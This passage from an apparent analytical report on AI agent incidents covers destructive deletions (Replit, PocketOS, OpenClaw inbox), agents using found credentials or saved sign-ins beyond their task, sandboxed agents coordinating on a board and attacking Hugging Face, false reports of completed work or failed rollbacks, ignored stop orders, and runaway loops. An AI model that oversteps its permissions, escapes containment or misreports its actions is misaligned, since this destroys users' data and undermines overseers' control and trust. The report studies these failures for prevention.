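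The types also don't match the wrong targets in ROGUE-AI. Zhong and colleagues classify the tilde case as incorrect tool use, but it also fits the definition of a wrong target, because the agent ran a valid deletion on the wrong path. The 32% in ROGUE-AI is therefore better evidence of what harmful actions affect than of why agents choose them.

### Whether more information would help

If a false picture of the system causes the harm, correcting that picture should prevent it. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a note after each tool output. When the note described the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the production database, the rate of harm fell for all five models, reaching 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the rate stayed between 83% and 98%. The rates in the study as a whole were only 18%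 to 33%, so the test evidently focused on situations where the models usually failed.

When a note gave only the fact, without the consequence, most of the harm still occurred. This suggests that agents fail not only because nobody has told them how the system is set up. An agent can have the relevant fact in its record and still not connect it with the command it is about to run. The Opus 5 agent, for example, had the address of the live database, since it typed that address into the command.

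Warnings of this kind also require somebody to know the hazard in advance. Zhong and colleagues tried a more general approach, an experimental file system that shows an agent which files each command has changed and lets it reverse the changes. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task.

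### Confusion or a single unchecked assumption

In all of these accidents, the agent was wrong about the system, but some agents were more derailed than others. The clearest sign of how derailed an agent was is how it responded to evidence against its assumption.

The Gemini CLI case shows the most confusion. One Hacker News commenter who went through the session noted that, after the command to move everything, the agent unexpectedly found the subfolders still in their old place. It then tried to move them one at a time. It should have checked where the first files had gone, but it treated the unexpected result as a small obstacle and continued. By the end, it was searching for files in a folder that neither it nor Gupta could find.

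The Opus 5 accident seems to have come from a single unchecked assumption. The agent was sending routine updates, and within minutes it wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer plainly that it had destroyed the database. The agent had a false picture of the system when it ran the command, and corrected it only after the data was lost.

The DataTalks.Club incident falls between the two. The agent followed a coherent plan to remove duplicates, and it had earlier advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate from the course platform. He declined in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. But the agent did not account for how replacing the state file had changed what its next command would delete. Grigorev made the same mistake and believed that only duplicates were being deleted until he found the course platform offline.

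In the tilde deletion, the agent overlooked the meaning of one character but showed no wider confusion, and it could not have seen evidence of its mistake until the command had run. Single decisions like this seem to matter in many accidents. Wang and colleagues made one edit to each of 208 harmful sessions, which included attacks, at the first harmful step. In 118 of them (57%), that edit was enough to remove the harm.

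## Losing or ignoring the user's instructions

An agent can change or delete something that its user told it earlier in the run to leave alone. Sometimes compaction has removed the instruction from the model's context, and sometimes the agent can still read the instruction but acts against it. The two failures look the same to the user, but a fix for one may not prevent the other.

Zhong and colleagues list unfollowed instructions as a cause in 56 of their 290 reports of file misuse (19%). They label 38 of these as cases where the agent ignored the instruction and 28 as cases where compaction removed it from the context. That adds up to 66, so at least ten reports have both labels. The total is probably more reliable than the split, because someone who files a report can see that the agent broke a rule but usually can't see what was in the model's context at the time.

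Al Hasan and Biswas found 89 cases of contextual forgetting among 547 incidents. These are a broader group because they include agents that lost track of a project's state. In one case, an agent relied on an eight-day-old documentation file and tried to overwrite a working production environment with redundant code. An agent can make that mistake without compaction. Neither count measures how the risk changes with the length of a run.

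### What compaction keeps and drops

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through a chat app. According to its documentation page *Compaction*, the current version compacts a conversation by having a model summarise the older messages and keeping the most recent ones word for word.

The summarising model doesn't always read the whole record. OpenClaw gives it at most 160,000 characters of conversation, or about 40,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). For a model with a context window of a million tokens, compaction starts at 750,000, so the summariser may read only about a twentieth of the record. Half of that limit is for the newest messages, and a quarter is for the user's older messages, because these contain the requests and corrections. OpenClaw trims each of these older messages to 2,000 characters and, if they still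 don't fit, includes a selection spread across the session.

An instruction can disappear because it never reaches the summariser or because the summariser leaves it out. Later compactions start from the previous summary, so they don't normally recover what it omitted. If each compaction had a 95% chance of preserving an instruction, the instruction would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten compactions.

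A better model can't solve this problem alone. Suppose one user has asked an agent only to suggest which emails to delete, while another has approved the deletions. If compaction reduces both sessions to a note that the user wants old email cleared, the model receives the same text in both cases. However capable it is, it must either risk deleting the first user's email without permission or ask the second user for permission they have already given.

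A more cautious or more capable model can't recover an instruction that the software has already cut, so the harness has to keep the instruction outside the part of the record it compacts, or enforce the user's limit itself. A more cautious model would still do less harm, because it would ask before a mass deletion. A more capable one might also write better summaries, since OpenClaw uses the session's own model to write them by default.

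### The inbox that OpenClaw cleared

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used OpenClaw to help with her email. Willison (2026) reproduces the account she posted on X in February 2026. She asked the agent to check her main inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", and told it to do nothing until she approved. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She wrote that her main inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her original instruction during the compaction.

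Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to search the inbox and delete messages in bulk. The agent described one step as a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February unless it was on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters. The agent continued and wrote a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old.

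Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She ended the run by killing all the processes on the machine, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Fortune (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox. The smaller figure fits better with the keep list and with Yue having interrupted the run.

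The weeks of successful tests gave her little warning, because a small inbox may never trigger compaction. Suppose compaction starts at 150,000 tokens and each email takes up 500. A test inbox of 100 emails uses 50,000 tokens, so the instruction stays in the context throughout. An inbox of 1,000 emails needs 500,000, so compaction has to happen before the agent finishes. Tests on the small inbox would only show how well the agent obeys the instruction while it is still in the context.

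Yue's explanation is plausible, but CoClaw, an unofficial site about OpenClaw, points out that nobody has independently confirmed it. Yue also thought a leftover instruction to "be proactive" might have caused the incident, although she had removed every one she could find from the agent's configuration files beforehand.

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence that it still had Yue's instruction in its context during the deletions and ignored it. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that when Yue asked afterwards whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. But her question had put the instruction back into the context, and a model can produce a fitting confession from a complaint alone.

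Compaction also can't easily explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop, because compaction is designed to keep the newest messages, and hers were the newest in the session. The harness may have held them back until the agent had finished its current series of commands, or the model may have read them and continued. The screenshot doesn't show which happened. If the model did read them, the agent ignored her instructions to stop after losing an earlier instruction.

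According to its current documentation, OpenClaw keeps a copy of the user's active request in the summary even after the original message has left the context. This might have helped Yue, because her limit was part of her request and a faithful copy would have included it. But if the required facts don't fit in the summary, OpenClaw stores the best version it has, which can still omit older details and pending requests.

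Windows Central also reports that the agent apologised and saved a rule to its memory to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. If the harness loads that rule into every session, compaction can't remove it, but the model can still disregard it. Giving the agent permission to read email but not delete it would have protected the inbox whether the agent lost the instruction or ignored it. Yue would have had to delete the emails she approved for deletion herself or grant the permission later.

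### The code freeze at SaaStr

Some agents break instructions they are unlikely to have lost. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a case from September 2025 in which a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live service without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely claimed to have reversed the change.

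The best-known example of an agent breaking an instruction happened two months earlier on Replit, a platform where users build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit to build an application and posting about his progress. The Stack reports that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

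Lemkin was enthusiastic at first, but by 17 July he was complaining that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and reports and had lied about a test result, according to TechTarget. He imposed a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the production database during the freeze.

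When Lemkin questioned the agent, it confirmed that it had run the command "npm run db:push" without asking, according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). In many projects, a command with this name changes a database's structure to match the code. The agent reported that the deletion had destroyed records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to Gizmodo, it also wrote that it had "panicked" after the database appeared empty.

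The agent next told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback, and it worked. SaaStr attributes the mistake partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and recovery. If that is right, the agent probably made up an answer because it lacked the information, and was not necessarily hiding anything. Lemkin could still have lost his data if he had believed it. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he had learned about such tools, he would have challenged the claim.

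Two other details of the case are easy to get wrong in retelling. Lemkin said in a video that he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports the remark right after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created, so he may have meant inventing records rather than breaking the freeze. He also complained about fake data and test reports on 17 July, before he reported the deletion, so not all of the agent's fabrications were attempts to conceal it.

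Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he called "unacceptable". The company began rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases. Masad also said the agent would have to search Replit's documentation, and that the company was working on a planning mode in which users could discuss a project without risking changes to the code. He pointed out that users could restore an entire project from Replit's backups with one click, and offered Lemkin a refund.

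Separating the development and production databases protects live data even from an agent that ignores a freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and for most apps the agent can access production data only through a read-only copy. An agent that ran the same command with this setup would change the development database, not the live one. Lemkin's freeze had no such protection. He concluded that there was no way to enforce one, since his instruction was only text that the model might not follow.

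There is fairly good but indirect evidence that the agent ignored the freeze rather than losing it to compaction. Wang and colleagues write that Lemkin had told it many times to make no changes without permission, and each repetition would have put the rule back into the context. On 20 July, Lemkin reported that the agent had broken a freeze again in their first exchange of the day. A long day's work can't have pushed that instruction out of the context, although the record may still have contained material from earlier days.

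The agent's confession adds little evidence because Lemkin had asked whether it deleted the database without permission during a freeze, which already contained most of the answer. The Stack notes that he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Masad's statement establishes that the deletion happened, but not what was in the model's context at the time.

An agent may break a rule it can read when the rule conflicts with its task. Wang and colleagues describe such a conflict at Replit, where a standing rule prohibited changes but the task seemed to require one. In such a conflict, each error message gives the model another reason to attempt a repair, while the rule may be a single sentence much earlier in the context. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, most of the harm remained when they restated the rule.

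### Whether these agents were derailed

If Yue's account is right, the OpenClaw agent derailed when compaction removed her instruction. She had asked for a list of suggestions, but the agent was now clearing an inbox. It did this consistently and efficiently, with a cut-off date, a list of messages to keep and a plan to continue until nothing old remained. The loss was larger because the agent could still delete email competently after losing track of what she wanted.

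The run counts as derailed because the agent's actions no longer fit what the user asked for. The model followed every instruction it still had, which is a good reason to blame the harness for the derailment. But judging the agent only against its remaining context would hide any loss of instructions, because breaking a lost instruction would never count as a failure.

The Replit agent is harder to classify. It broke the code freeze, but that could have been overreach rather than derailment. Its report that the database appeared empty is better evidence of derailment. If it deleted the live data because it falsely believed there was nothing to lose, it had lost track of the system's real state. Obeying the freeze would have prevented the deletion despite that false belief.

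That reading depends on the agent's own explanation of why it ran the command, which may be no more reliable than its claim about the rollback. On the public evidence, the Replit agent overreached and was probably also derailed, though it was confused about the database rather than the freeze. A reminder just before the first deletion might well have saved Yue's emails, but Lemkin had already given his agent many reminders.

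## From a blocked step to wider access

When an agent hits an error that it can't fix with the access it has, the safe response is to stop and tell the user. Agents sometimes look for a workaround instead, and may use a password or an account that nobody meant them to use for the job.

### How an error turns into a search for access

Suppose a user asks an agent to update the test copy of a website, and the server rejects the agent's login. The agent tries again and gets the same error. It checks the settings for a typo, then searches the computer for the right login. It finds an administrator's key in an old script, where the user saved it months ago for a different purpose. The key works, so the agent can now do things that its own login never allowed, such as deleting the server and building a new one, which would get rid of the error.

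Almost every step in this sequence is ordinary debugging. Human programmers also read settings files when a login fails, but they usually know whose key they have found, or they ask. The agent's context contains the task, the error blocking it, and the key, but often nothing to show that the key is off limits, because the file rarely lists who may use it.

An agent can widen its access without aiming to gain power. Grace's pseudo-agents have no reason to seize every resource that might serve some grand objective, but a blocked step gives them enough reason to use a password. The incidents that Wang and colleagues never managed to reproduce include three from evaluations of AI models. In these, the agent had to take a step that nothing in its task motivated, such as reaching a machine outside the test, and no model took it. Three failed replications are weak evidence, but they fit the explanation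 that agents widen their access because something obstructs the task.

The detour is also short enough that an unreliable agent will usually complete it. An agent with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step completes a five-step detour 95% of the time.

Agents tend to take the most direct route they know, even when a safer one is available. Wang and colleagues tested this on replications in which the models usually caused harm but had a safe way to finish the task. The models still caused harm in 67% to 100% of sessions. When the user's request named the safe route, they caused harm in 17% to 60%.

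### Reports of bypassed access controls

Al Hasan and Biswas label 100 of their 547 incidents (18.3%) as authorization bypasses. In one of these, an agent left its permitted directory and changed source files in a separate project. None of the 185 research papers they reviewed for comparison dealt with this kind of failure.

A blocked step can lead an agent to seek wider access, as in a report that Al Hasan and Biswas use to illustrate leaked secrets. A developer asked an agent to find out why part of a web service was returning an authorization error. The agent could have asked for a test login, but it searched the developer's computer for credentials instead. It took secrets from a settings file and put them into its next request, which left them in the logs of an outside service. Al Hasan and Biswas think agents handle a file of passwords with no more care than any other text file, and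 they list this as a contributing factor in 141 incidents.

They also argue that agents rarely halt when they can't complete a task. In the bug-fixing incidents, they counted 155 unauthorized modifications and 76 cases of deception, which they define as claiming without evidence to have done something. In the set-up and configuration incidents, they counted another 155 unauthorized modifications, along with 32 leaks of sensitive data as agents searched logs and environment variables for a solution. These counts show that some agents continue when they should stop, but not how many, because a user whose agent halts and asks for help has no safety failure to report.

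In ROGUE-AI, the nearest category is goal overreach, in which an agent pursues its goal by exceeding its scope, tampering with tests or escaping a sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it). Of the 199 eligible incidents, 27 fall into this category, and 21 of those happened in AI companies' evaluation environments. Evaluators look for such behaviour and can read the record of each run, so they are more likely to notice it than ordinary users. In the nine replications of this category, the five models caused harm in 21% to 45% of incident sessions.

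### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 an agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing changes before release. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, at the company's hosting provider, Railway.

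To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account. It searched for one and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He hadn't known that it would also authorise other operations on the account, including deletion.

The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which belonged to the live service. Railway's system accepted the token and completed the deletion in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation. The backups were deleted too because, according to Crane, Railway kept them in the same volume.

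According to Crane, the agent decided on the deletion first and then looked for the access to carry it out. If he has the order right, the agent had chosen a drastic repair for a small fault before it found a powerful key, and the missing permission was one more obstacle to that repair.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether other environments shared the volume. If that is true, the agent was derailed as well as overreaching, because it was wrong about what it was deleting and used a token that nobody had given it for that purpose. As with the agents at Replit and OpenClaw, an explanation given after the event is weak evidence of what led to the action, but Railway's own account confirms the request, the token and the deletion.

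The agent also wrote that it had violated every principle in its instructions, and Crane treats this as a confession. One of the rules it cited forbids destructive git commands without an explicit request. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. A careful reader would extend the rule to deleting a database, which is much worse than losing a version of the code, but a model could have followed the wording and still deleted it. The rule was therefore a poor safeguard even for a model that follows instructions closely. The agent did, by its own account, break another instruction it quoted, which was never to guess.

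### Where the accounts of PocketOS conflict

Reports differ on the agent's task. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says PocketOS used the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment. Crane, who gives the only first-hand account of the assignment, says it was in staging. TechSpot's description fits the access the agent ended up with. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it was trying to fix something unrelated.

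The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane writes that it happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after Railway promoted a product for AI agents on 23 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives 27 April, which is probably when the news spread.

Accounts disagree most about how much data PocketOS lost. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had recovered the database and that the customer was running again "with all their data". He explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups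 at another site. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery.

These statements are compatible, since Crane's came first. They suggest that PocketOS lost the use of up to three months of data for a day or more, and probably lost little or nothing permanently, though Railway has a commercial interest in reporting a full recovery. The OECD's summary, which an AI system wrote, mentions significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. But 30 hours is how long Crane had waited for an answer about recovery, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup.

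The loss was temporary, but on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about whether Railway tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that nobody can restrict one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab responds that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project, or to one environment within a project, but that this one covered the entire account. He concedes that Railway's set-up process made it hard to tell which kind to choose. Whichever of them is right, a token for changing web domains could delete a database. With a token limited to staging, the agent would probably have got another error instead of deleting the database, though it might then have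 kept searching.

### Kiro at Amazon

Unlike the PocketOS agent, which had to look for access, Amazon's coding agent Kiro seems to have had it from the start. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and that it decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

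Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. In its rebuttal, it blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual work. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts, and that an engineer was using a role (a set of permissions) broader than expected.

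The two sides disagree mainly about blame. In its rebuttal, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. If it did, the deletion happened because the agent chose it and the misconfigured role allowed it. Amazon points out that an engineer with the same role could also have deleted everything, but an engineer might well have chosen a smaller repair. Amazon has since required a second person to review production access, which would help against rash actions by engineers as well as agents.

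The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in Fortune in March that Amazon had held a mandatory meeting about several outages, some of which the Financial Times linked to AI coding features based on internal documents.

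Wang and colleagues ran 30 sessions of the reported Kiro set-up with GPT-5.6-luna, and it never deleted the environment. This doesn't settle what Kiro did. They point out that reports of this kind describe the harmful command but little of the session before it, so their version may lack whatever made a rebuild look reasonable.

### Repairs that outgrow the fault

Kiro and the PocketOS agent apparently went straight to a drastic repair. In escalating repair, the damage instead builds up over several attempts. After a failed fix, the newest item in the agent's record is a new error, which the agent treats as the next problem to solve. Returning to the state before the first fix would often be better, but that is only possible if someone saved that state, and the agent is unlikely to get the idea from the error message.

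Al Hasan and Biswas describe an eight-hour debugging session in which an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 replacement lines that didn't work. The user reported that this compromised 23 days of development. They attribute the loss to the agent's inability to backtrack.

Another agent in the same collection detected a process using 401% of the processor, or about four fully occupied cores on the usual scale. The agent responded by starting more background servers, which made the overload worse. It may have mistaken the overload for a stopped server, because a server on an overloaded machine may answer slowly or not at all. Starting a server is the right fix when one has stopped, but here each new server takes capacity from the others and slows them further.

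Reports of drastic repairs can be wrong about what the agent did. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's forum, johanstivenrengifo wrote that Railway's built-in agent, asked only to analyse a connection error, deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty one. Another customer, danniel-porto, reported something similar in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* after asking why a database had crashed. Railway's support bot replied to danniel-porto that the screenshots showed both of the agent's changes as discarded, so they had never taken effect. Abdelwahab writes that the built-in agent holds every destructive operation for the user to review. The first customer may also have mistaken a proposal for a completed change, though nobody from Railway replied before that customer marked the matter as solved.

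### The saved sign-in on a Medicare portal

An agent that works in a browser may not need to search for a credential, because the browser often stores the user's sign-ins. This appears relevant to an incident that Australia's government began investigating in September 2026. Wang and colleagues report that an OpenAI agent had entered official health portals, including one with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

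Wang and colleagues recreated this incident in a simulated portal with a restricted area. The five models they tested used the browser's saved sign-in to enter that area in 14 of 15 incident sessions and in none of 30 control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna was the model that stayed out in the remaining incident session. In further tests, it entered the area in 21 of 30 incident sessions and in none of 60 control sessions.

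The 14 of 15 result is more informative than the comparison with the controls, because the researchers designed the controls to make the harm impossible. It shows that current models from four companies will readily use an available sign-in even when the task doesn't call for it. Harm here means access outside the task, whether or not the agent deleted or published anything. The replication can't establish how the OpenAI agent got into the real portals.

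Blocking one way of using the sign-in didn't always stop GPT-5.6-luna from using another. When a check refused to fill in the saved password but the site offered another way to use the existing login, the model used that option in one of three sessions.

### Stuck agents that asked each other for help

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through cybersecurity tests, in sandboxes that should have kept them apart. METR, which read the agents' messages and transcripts, found that some agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat through an internal OpenAI service and noticed agents from other sandboxes there. One of them started a message board and asked in the first post for help with a task it couldn't complete. The board eventually held over 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. Without direction from a human attacker, 700 of these agents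 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that the agents reached internal datasets and service credentials and moved into several of its internal clusters over a weekend.

To test whether an agent with an impossible task will stall, Wang and colleagues replicated the first part of the incident, in which agents began to coordinate. They ran 70 agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, each in its own container on an offline network. Half of them couldn't finish because they lacked their decryption key, which had gone to a different agent by mistake, according to a note in their workspace. A configuration file listed a shared message board that nobody had assigned to the agents, and no rule prohibited its use. In the control, the same line of the file listed a read-only copy of some data instead, although the board was still running.

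Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for it on the board. The first request came 62 seconds into the run. All 35 read other agents' posts. None of the 70 agents in the control posted, but some of them had their key and no reason to ask. The closest comparison is therefore between 11 of 35 stuck agents and none of about 35 in the control. Agents within a run also weren't independent, because one agent's post could prompt another's. The experiment is good evidence that a listed board can trigger this behaviour, but it gives only a rough estimate of the share of stuck agents that will join in.

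Asking for a missing key on a board is fairly innocent when no rule forbids it. In a variation that comes closer to overreach, the researchers added a rule against messaging other workers and ran 100 agents, half of them without a key. Of the 50 agents without a key, 39 posted anyway. That is a larger share than in the run without the rule, but the prompt also had a new sentence about scoring, so the rule itself may not have caused the increase.

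None of the requests succeeded. Across the runs, none of the 233 agents that held another agent's key opened the board, and no agent handed over a key. The agents holding the keys could finish their own work, so they had little reason to look at the board. At OpenAI, more than a thousand agents were willing to use the board when the first request for help came, and there was a way out of the sandbox that the offline replication couldn't recreate.

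## Loops, runaway costs and unwanted messages

An agent that can't complete a step may also keep repeating it. Few recorded incidents involve such loops, but a loop can affect other people when the agent keeps sending messages or making requests to somebody else's service.

### How a loop forms

The agent loop normally ends when the model stops calling tools and gives its answer. It continues if something repeatedly returns control to the model and no firm limit applies.

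Suppose a user asks an agent for a travel plan, and the harness expects the plan in a fixed format. The parser, the code that reads this format, finds a missing bracket and reports an error. The harness calls the model again, and the model makes the same mistake. If the harness doesn't limit the number of attempts, this can repeat indefinitely. The same loop can occur when the plan is correctly formatted but fails a check, for example because the hotel is over budget and no cheaper one exists. An agent can also loop without any error. If the harness continues for as long as the model requests tools, a model that follows every web search with another one never finishes.

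Retrying is usually sensible. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of producing a valid plan, only one job in 1,000 needs more than three attempts. Retries turn into a runaway loop when the cause of the failure doesn't change, as with the hotel, because each new attempt is likely to fail for the same reason as the first.

Hou, Wang and colleagues call this failure an infinite agentic loop in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026). They point out that popular frameworks for building agents already offer limits. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, ends a run with an error if the run exceeds a maximum number of turns. But developers sometimes leave these limits out or put them in the wrong place. A developer might limit an agent to ten turns, while separate code checks the agent's answer and restarts it after every rejection. Each run stops after ten turns, but nothing limits the number of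 restarts.

### Missing limits in published code

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that looks for such loops in an agent's source code without running it. It translates code written for any of eight frameworks into a common description. This step matters because a framework can create a loop through its settings, with no loop command in the developer's code. IAL-Scan then maps which actions can trigger which others and searches the map for cycles that include a costly action, such as a model call, or that keep adding to the record. It discards any cycle that a limit covers. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, because the model may never produce that output.

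The researchers applied IAL-Scan to 6,549 agent projects on GitHub. The code analysis found 340 possible loops, a language model narrowed these to 74, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of the 74 (91.9%), in 47 projects. The other six were real cycles, but they had limits that the program failed to recognise.

The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those examined, but the true share is higher by an unknown amount. Hou and colleagues found seven more loops when they reviewed the output of two simpler methods on a subset of the projects. IAL-Scan also isn't designed to find agents that make no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code. However, the 68 cases are places where an agent could loop, and Hou and colleagues did not check whether any user had run into one.

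Unlimited retries, unlimited tool requests and conversations between agents with no limit on turns account for 47 of the 68 cases. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, for example, if the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the record and calls the model again, however often this has already failed. In another project, LiteRAG, the code ignores the parser's error and keeps requesting a new plan until the parser can read one.

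Hou and colleagues judge that 65 of the 68 loops could exhaust the budget for model calls. The same number could cause a denial of service, in which the loop ties up the model and other users can't get answers. Nineteen could fill the context window, and five could use up an outside service's request limit. The researchers warn that loops can repeat actions with outside effects, but they did not include data loss in the impacts they counted.

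### The cost of a loop

Long loops become expensive because the harness normally resends the whole record with every call. If each call adds k tokens, the first call reads k tokens, the second reads 2k and the nth reads nk. Over n calls, the model reads

k + 2k + … + nk = k·n(n+1)/2 tokens.

At k = 2,000, 50 calls read 2.55 million tokens and 500 calls read 250.5 million, so ten times as many calls cost about 98 times as much.

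The table assumes a price of $5 per million tokens read. Prices vary between models, and the costs change in proportion.

| | 50 calls | 500 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 2.55 million | 250.5 million |
| Cost without caching | $12.75 | $1,252.50 |
| Cost with caching | $1.73 | $129.75 |

With caching, the provider stores its processed version of the unchanged part of the record and charges less for reading it again. In the table, this rereading is assumed to cost a tenth of the full price, so only the 2,000 new tokens in each call are charged in full. This saves almost 90% on the long loop, but the cost still grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. The saving disappears if the stored version expires between calls or if the harness changes the beginning of the record.

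Compaction also limits the cost. Without it, the record would reach a million tokens by the 500th call. If the harness keeps the record to 100,000 tokens or fewer, the 500 calls read at most 47.55 million tokens in total, which costs about $238 without caching. The maximum cost per call stops rising after the 50th call. These figures exclude the text the model writes, which usually costs more per token but grows only in proportion to the number of calls.

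At ten seconds per call, 500 calls take about 83 minutes. One such loop is an unpleasant surprise for an individual and a small expense for most companies, but a company running 100 agents with the same fault could spend about $125,000 in that time without caching or compaction. Actual bills are harder to find than estimates. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions cost overruns among OpenClaw users but gives no amounts.

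### Agents that kept each other talking

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers interact with a group of OpenClaw agents over two weeks and encouraged the researchers to try to break the systems. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine with unrestricted shell access, and the agents had email accounts and a chat server.

The looping tests followed a false alarm. Two agents appeared to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one down, but a person had in fact been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop in four ways, each time through requests from someone who did not own the agents.

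An open-ended instruction did not send an agent called Ash into an endless loop. When a researcher asked it to keep checking for modified files until nothing had changed, Ash found one such file, waited about three minutes and stopped.

The researcher next asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would create a new change. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the set-up was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly warned of wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version. Loops like these are easy to miss because the agent has finished and reported success. A limit on the agent's turns wouldn't stop them, since the scripts run without the agent.

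In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to discuss their projects. Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. This was the clearest derailment of the four attempts, but Flux resolved the confusion after only about six minutes.

The long loop began on the fourth attempt, when the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In that time, they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

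The nine-day conversation is weak evidence that agents fall into endless exchanges by themselves, because the two agents were following an instruction that set no end point. It was also cheap, at 30 cents for 60,000 tokens priced at $5 per million. If the 60,000 tokens include only what the agents wrote, in messages of perhaps 300 tokens, rereading the conversation for every reply would bring the total to about 6 million tokens, or $30. The background jobs are more worrying, because agents created them in response to requests that sounded routine.

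### Vending-Bench and the email to the FBI

Agents have also fallen into loops without anyone trying to cause one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine to run, with $500 to start with and a $2 daily fee. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but every model had runs that derailed.

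Most of these failures began when an agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. They hadn't, so its attempt to restock the machine produced an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents often tried to fix something else.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided that the business was failing and declared it closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it emailed the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report a financial cybercrime. The FBI received nothing, because the email system was simulated. Whenever the model answered without using a tool, the harness prompted it to continue its mission. The model refused each time, saying that the business no longer existed, and the exchange went on for hundreds of messages.

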